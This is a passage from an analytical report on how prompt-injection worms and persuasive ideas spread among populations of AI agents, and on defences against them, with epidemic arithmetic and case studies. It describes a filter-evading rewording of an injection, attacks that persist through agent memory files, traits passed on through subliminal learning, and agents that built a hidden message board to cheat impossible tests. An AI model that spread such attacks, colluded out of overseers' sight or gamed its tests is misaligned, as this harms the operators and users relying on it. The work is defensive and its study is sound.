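Wu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knew about the defence, had a copy of the cure and used it to make a new infectious picture. The second outbreak peaked well below the first. They argue that defenders have a built-in advantage because a cure only has to rank highly, while an infectious picture must also cause harm. The test covered one attack on a small model from 2023, in a simulation where a single score determines what spreads. Agents that exchange text have no equivalent score, so it is unclear what a cure for a prompt worm would look like.

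The cure may also make conversations repetitive as the same one or two pictures circulate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a cure can't fully recover lost information, although one version, made from the infectious picture itself, restored much of what the original picture had conveyed. Companies might also object to strangers' software altering their agents' albums, even with good intentions.

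### Vaccines and cooperation

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested a vaccine that agents receive before any attack. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction meant to make the group cause an explosion. The vaccine was a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request, either by refusing it (the passive version) or by refusing it and warning the other agents (the active version). For comparison, the researchers gave some agents a general safety instruction instead, also in passive and active versions.

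The researchers measured security by how often the laboratory avoided the explosion, and cooperation by how often agents agreed to odd but harmless requests.

| Defence | Explosion avoided | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

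Only the safety instructions therefore imposed the "tax" in the paper's title. They made agents suspicious of unusual requests in general, while agents with a vaccine cooperated as much as before. A vaccine's example may have shown agents what a malicious request looks like more precisely than a warning could. The active vaccine cut the rate of explosions by more than half, but its lead over the instructions is small enough to be due to chance.

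The averages hide large differences between models. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o-mini, which failed half the time with or without it, but the active vaccine raised its success rate to 86 percent. For GPT-3.5, both safety instructions made explosions more common.

All five models came from OpenAI and date from 2024 or earlier. Peigné and colleagues tested 12 simple attack messages and did not test an attacker who adapted to the vaccines. They acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. The experiment supports measuring lost cooperation more strongly than it supports using false memories to protect current agents.

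### Defences against ordinary argument

Most of these defences would do little against recruitment, because an honest argument contains no hidden command for a filter to find, and a good paraphrase preserves its reasons. A signature confirms only that the request for help came from a colleague. The vaccines prepare agents for malicious orders, but not for a peer's truthful remark that everyone else is skipping the tests.

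Cutting off contact between agents works whatever their messages contain, because an agent can't join a group it can't find. But the July agents built their own message board out of folder names in a software repository, so a company would have to control every place where one agent can leave something for another to read. Monitoring which agents communicate with each other could help, because tens of thousands of messages in a repository meant for software look abnormal even if each one is polite and reasonable.

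Limiting what agents can do is the most promising defense, because it works even after an agent has been persuaded. Under Zha and Wang's rules, an agent that had read its peers' posts would have needed approval to run commands or send messages, so it could not have taken part even if it had been completely persuaded. CaMeL would keep the posts away from the planner, so no argument in them could add a step to the plan.

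Neither design helps much when the goal comes from the agent's own task. Many of the July agents were already trying to pass an impossible test before they met any peers, and a planner with that goal might have written a plan to search for a way to cheat. The designs also can't protect decisions that require weighing a colleague's reasons. If a plan lets a quarantined model approve or reject a change, a persuasive note can't make the model steal passwords, but it can still get a bad change approved.

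### Testing defences together

Researchers have mostly tested these defences one at a time. Chu argues that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack on another part, so a company needs several controls. Whether a set of defences is enough depends on which attacks each one misses. If filtering, quarantine and restarts each work on 40 percent of attacks on average, some attacks may escape all three. Those attacks would still have a reproduction number of 4 in the Agent Smith example.

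A convincing test would give an attacker a full description of the combined defences and a fixed budget to develop new attacks against them. The agents would do real work over many sessions, because some attacks take effect only in later sessions. Researchers would also need to vary how the agents are connected. The post *architecture matters for multi agent security* describes experiments with six models in which the safest network layout in one setting was the riskiest in another.

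The test should start many separate outbreaks, each from one compromised agent, and count how many others that agent compromises before someone stops it. With 200 outbreaks and an average of 0.8 agents compromised in each, the margin of error would be about 0.12, enough to show that the reproduction number is below one for those attacks. If a few highly connected agents cause most of the spread, the margin would be wider and the test would need more outbreaks. Researchers should report the result for the most effective attack as well as the average, because a real attacker would use that one.

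Researchers should then switch off each defence in turn to see whether it contributes anything the others don't, and repeat the test with the injected commands replaced by honest arguments for joining a harmful effort. In each run, they should also count the healthy agents isolated and the ordinary tasks left unfinished. A low reproduction number means little unless the agents can still do their work, since a company could bring it to zero by forbidding its agents to communicate.

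## Can patching and replacing models outrun the spread?

Defences already in place can keep the reproduction number below one. When a new attack gets past them, defenders have to respond while it spreads, and the result depends on how quickly they can do so.

### How long a response takes

To stop an attack, defenders have to notice that something is wrong, work out how the attack works, build a fix, test that it doesn't disrupt ordinary work, and deploy it to every agent. Companies rarely publish dates for each of these five stages, but some are known from a few recent cases.

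| Stage | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | From the first post on the July message board until OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | 12 days |
| Diagnosing | From Måløy's report of the Copilot worm in Word until Microsoft confirmed it | 25 days |
| Building, testing and deploying | From that confirmation until the first fix | About a week |
| Replacing a failed fix | From the first fix for the Word worm until the second | About 100 days |
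| Everything after the report | Reprompt, a flaw in Copilot Personal | About 135 days |

Reprompt let an attacker steal a user's data after one click on a link. The flaw was reported on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its regular monthly update in January 2026, according to Particle's *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*.

Researchers found both Copilot flaws and reported the details to Microsoft, so the company did not have to spend time discovering them and had less reason to hurry than in a live outbreak. The one-week figure may also be too short, because Microsoft shipped that fix inside a redesigned editing feature that it had probably begun earlier.

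A fix can reach customers very quickly when one company runs the service. iTnews reports that Microsoft fixed another flaw Måløy found, this one in Copilot's memory, for every customer, and customers didn't have to do anything. But its fix for a flaw in Outlook works only if the customer has turned on a setting that flags outside senders.

### What a delay costs

In the earlier example, one agent in a million starts out infected, the transmission rate is 0.8 and the recovery rate is 0.1. The outbreak reaches half its eventual size at about round 45. The table shows how long defenders have before then, depending on when they notice the outbreak and how often agents chat.

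| Noticed at | Share infected | One chat a minute | One chat an hour | One chat a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 20 | 0.04% | 25 minutes | 25 hours | 600 hours (25 days) |
| Round 30 | 0.8% | 15 minutes | 15 hours | 360 hours (15 days) |
| Round 40 | 13% | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 120 hours (5 days) |
| Round 50 | 61% | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Even in the quietest population, defenders who noticed the spread at round 20 would have only as much time as Microsoft took to confirm the Word worm. If agents chatted hourly, defenders might have time to write a filter, but probably not to train a new model. If agents chatted every minute, only an automatic response could work in time.

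Early in the outbreak, every ten rounds of delay multiplies the number of infected agents by about 20. But detecting the outbreak sooner requires testing more agents. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one infected agent, a defender with a perfect test would have to check about 7,400 agents at random in round 20, compared with about 370 in round 30.

A partial fix buys more time the earlier it arrives. Suppose a filter halves the transmission rate to 0.4.

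| Filter deployed | A quarter of all agents infected by |
|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | Round 131 |
| Round 20 | Round 91 |
| Round 30 | Round 71 |
| Round 40 | Round 50 |
| Never | Round 43 |

Halving transmission slows the outbreak by more than half because agents keep recovering at the same rate. Gu and colleagues give a formula for the time an outbreak needs to reach a chosen share of agents, and its main factor, 2/(β − 2γ), rises from 3.3 rounds to 10. The outbreak still grows, so the filter only gives defenders more time to find a better defense, and a filter deployed at round 40 gains them just seven rounds.

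### Code Red and Slammer

Two worms spread through ordinary software even though a fix already existed. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, tracked a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in 2001. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. On 19 July, 23 days later, the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. The worm stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to.

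People expected the worm to return on 1 August, and news coverage was heavy. Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of the infected computers every day and found that the patched share rose by an average of just 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July. It climbed from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm returned on schedule and infected about 275,000 machines in a day.

Many of these machines belonged to homes and small businesses. Some were probably office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. People who run agents on their own computers may be similarly slow to update them, whereas a company that hosts its model centrally can avoid most of this delay.

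The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. A patch had been available since the previous July, but once the worm was released, it spread too fast for anyone to act. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

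Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. This relieved congested networks but did almost nothing to limit the infection, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

An outbreak among AI agents would probably spread at a speed closer to Code Red's than to Slammer's. In the example, infections double every 2.3 rounds, so agents would match Code Red if they chatted every 16 minutes, but they would have to chat every four seconds to match Slammer. Language models can rarely read a message, act on it and write to another agent that fast. Infections could still jump suddenly if an infected agent edited a file that thousands of other agents read.

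### Filters and retraining

Defenders can update a filter, retrain the model, restart agents from a clean state or rotate to a different model.

| Response | Effect on the outbreak | Likely speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter update | Lowers transmission of attacks it recognises | Hours to weeks | Reworded attacks |
| Retraining | Lowers transmission of a wider family of attacks | Weeks to months | Unfamiliar attacks |
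| Clean restart | Raises recovery | Minutes to hours | The original weakness, poisoned files |
| Rotation | Raises or lowers transmission, depending on the new model | Hours, if a replacement is ready | Shared weaknesses, poisoned files |

The speeds are rough judgements, since nobody has published a comparison.

Filters are quick to change but easy to get around, as Måløy showed when he reworded his attack on Word. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* explains that his prompt presented the copying as source tracking and formatting for readability, both normal requests to a writing assistant. Måløy argues that a filter that could recognise such an attack would have to be about as capable as the model it protects and read the same untrusted text.

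A warning in an agent's standing instructions is even quicker to add. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning against ideas that spread because agents adopt them and urge others to do the same. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to win the others over to a cause, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy over humans. An agent counted as infected only if, at the end of the run, its memory file clearly advocated the cause.

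A brief warning about such ideas made agents almost completely immune. This is encouraging because a company could add a few lines to every agent within minutes. But an attacker who knew about the warning could develop new messages against agents that had it, so the protection might not last.

Retraining can cover more variations. OpenAI has used increasingly strong automated attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.3, over about six months. This made attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning far less successful, but OpenAI hasn't said how much time passed between discovering that attack and releasing a model trained to resist it. If such fixes wait for the next release, they will arrive far too late to stop an outbreak already under way, though they may prevent the following one.

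### Restarting without a fix

Restarting a computer removed Code Red, which existed only in memory, but didn't fix the flaw, so the computer could be infected again as soon as it went back online. On 19 July so many machines were spreading the worm that it infected many others while their owners were installing the patch.

Agents have the same problem. If operators restart the population in round 50, when 610,000 agents are infected, but miss one infected agent in a thousand, 610 infected agents remain. These can rebuild the outbreak to half its full size in about 24 rounds, because every restarted agent is as vulnerable as before.

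Patching agents without restarting them also leaves existing infections in place. If defenders deployed a perfect patch in round 40, no more agents would become infected, but 134,000 would still carry the infection. At a recovery rate of 0.1, that number would take nearly 50 rounds to fall below 1,000. The safest order is to disconnect an agent, restore it, apply the fix and only then reconnect it.

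Frequent restarts can contain an outbreak without any fix or even detection. In the example, the outbreak dies out if operators restart a random third of all agents every round. If agents chat once a day, each one restarts about every three days, which might be tolerable. If they chat every minute, each one restarts about every three minutes, which would make long tasks impossible.

All of this assumes that a restart removes the infection. CodeRedII, a separate worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, survived a reboot. It also waited a day before spreading, so logs from the time it became active didn't show how it had arrived.

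Some attacks on Copilot also outlast a session. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that Reprompt kept stealing data after the user closed the chat. Before Microsoft fixed the memory flaw, a malicious web page could make Copilot save a memory that persisted across sessions until somebody deleted it. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other attacks that persisted in Copilot's memory and stole data. Microsoft has patched those too.

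Papadopoulos and colleagues built this kind of persistence into a second experiment. Agents met briefly, exchanged messages and lost their context before the next meeting. The ideas spread anyway, because agents wrote them into memory and configuration files with instructions to copy them onward. Operators therefore have to clear an agent's context and restore its files from before the infection, which requires knowing when the infection began.

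### Changing to a different model

Replacing a model works if the new one resists the attack. On 14 July 2026, Microsoft tried this against the Word worm by moving Copilot to GPT-5.5. Måløy had beaten the new version by the next day. iTnews reports that he did this "using GPT-5.6", which could mean that GPT-5.6 helped him write the attack or that the attack worked on GPT-5.6.

*Mind Viruses* reports more mixed results. The AI supremacy idea spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Switching from Gemini to Haiku would have stopped that idea, but not the whale idea, which spread on both. Defenders would need to test a replacement model against the actual attack before switching, because a model that doesn't spread one message can still spread another.

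Rotation also does little if the new model inherits the old one's memory files and obeys a poisoned note in them.

An organisation could instead run several models all the time. This helps if it lowers the agents' average susceptibility. Moving half the agents to an immune model halves the reproduction number, which is enough to stop an outbreak if the number was below two. Adding a more susceptible model raises the number.

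Suppose a company runs all its agents on a strong model, and an attack has a transmission rate of 0.16 on that model. At a recovery rate of 0.1, the reproduction number is 0.8, so the attack dies out. The company then moves half its agents to a cheaper model, where the transmission rate is 0.4, to depend less on one supplier. This raises the reproduction number to 1.4, so the attack now spreads, and the agents still on the strong model encounter more infected agents than before.

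A second model also gives an attacker another way in. If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a working attack on each of two models, the chance of breaking at least one is 19 percent. But an attack that works on only one model can infect at most half the agents. In that case, diversity makes outbreaks more frequent but smaller. This is a good trade for a company that fears losing everything at once, but a bad one if a single compromised agent can do irreversible damage.

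### Traits that pass through training data

A compromise might also survive a model's replacement, because companies often train new models on the output of older ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from such data even when the data is unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction, such as to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before the training.

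The teacher in this design has only an instruction in its context. An agent subverted by a prompt could therefore also become a teacher if a company later trained a model on its work. Filtering suspicious text out of the training data might not remove the effect.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why this can happen when the two models start out identical. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be their shared starting weights, and treat the teacher as a model with weights θ<sub>0</sub> + εu, where u is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is the size of that change. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by d, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

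|d|<sup>2</sup> − 2ε(d · u)

When d points even partly in the direction of u, the second term is negative, and for a small enough d it outweighs the first. The student then moves closer to the teacher, and part of that movement strengthens the trait. In a model with different starting weights, moving in the same direction would not generally produce the same trait.

This fits the main limit on the effect, which is that it spreads poorly between different models. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that the effect can cross between different models, but usually only weakly. They compared student models with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher model.

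| Student's relation to the teacher | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows come from models with only 160 million parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the models that run agents.

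More worrying traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's name. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

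These students were trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words or numbers, which contain more information than its finished text. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, but someone training on saved transcripts usually doesn't. In some tests, transfer was much weaker or absent without them.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable route. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9 percent. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, though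 in a far smaller model.

When a company replaces a compromised model, the risk of passing on bad behaviour through hidden signals in the training data is greatest if the successor is built on the same base model and trained on the old agents' work. Choosing a different base model, or using only data from before the infection, should remove most of that risk. Ordinary training on bad behaviour is probably a bigger concern. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after a wipe because earlier training had reinforced the habit, which didn't require a hidden signal.

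### An attacker who keeps changing the attack

Code Red's most damaging version came from a tiny edit. The first version, released on 12 July 2001, gave every infected machine the same list of addresses to attack, so the copies mostly attacked the same computers. A week later, an otherwise identical version gave each machine its own random list and infected 359,000 computers.

Microsoft's patch stopped both versions of Code Red, as well as CodeRedII, because it removed the flaw they all used. Prompt injection has no such patch, so each fix stops some attacks and misses others. A company that hosts its own AI model can, however, deploy these fixes faster than Microsoft's patch reached web servers in 2001.

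To keep up with new variants, defenders have to meet two conditions. They must stop each one before it spreads too far. If infections grow at a rate r per round and defenders can tolerate M infected agents, they have to respond within about

T = ln(M)/r

rounds of the first infection. In the example, r is 0.3. Keeping each outbreak below 10,000 agents, or 1 percent of the population, allows about 31 rounds for the whole response, including the time before anyone notices.

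Defenders must also avoid falling further behind. Suppose attackers produce v variants a month that would work on agents without new fixes, defenders deploy f fixes a month, and each fix stops k variants on average, including some that nobody has written yet. Defenders keep up if f × k is at least v. For example, if attackers produce 20 variants a month and defenders deploy two fixes, each fix must stop at least ten variants on average.

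Microsoft fell well short of this in the Word case. Its second fix came about 100 days after the first and lasted a day. If Måløy could have kept finding a variant a day, each fix would have had to stop about 100 of them. He knew the product unusually well, and nobody was using the attack to cause harm, so this ratio may be close to a worst case. But fixes elsewhere in Copilot have also left room for similar attacks. Seven months after the Reprompt fix, Microsoft patched another flaw that let a crafted link run instructions and steal data, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The security company Varonis had found both flaws.

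Attackers can automate the search for variants. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite a set of prompts, measured how well each version spread, and repeated the process using the results. But when prompts were developed in a setup where the first infected agent could message every other agent, they spread poorly if they had to pass through a single intermediary. Harmful ideas also spread less well than harmless ones.

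Defenders can run the same kind of search, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and can do so before they release a model. This raises k, because a model trained on thousands of attacks may resist others like them. But an attacker may need only one good variant, and a population that takes 40 rounds to respond could lose over 100,000 agents to it.

### Timing a response

None of the published cases gives the values needed to tell whether a fix would outpace the spread. Microsoft's disclosures don't separate the time spent on building, testing and deployment, or show how long the company would have taken to notice an attack that nobody reported. No company has published how often its agents exchange messages, so response times can't be converted into rounds.

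How many variants each fix stops is just as important and also unknown. Researchers could measure it by collecting many working variants, hiding half of them from the developer and testing the fix on the hidden half. They could then ask attackers to beat the fixed version and record the time and money each success took. Repeating this over several releases would show whether attacks are getting more expensive to find even as computing power gets cheaper.

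A company could measure its own response with a drill. It would release a harmless self-copying message into an isolated copy of its agent population without telling the security team, then record when the first alert came, when the team diagnosed the problem, when the fix was ready and when the last agent received it. It would also put the message in some agents' memory files to measure how many become infected again after a restart. A second drill with a reworded message would show how well the first fix still worked.
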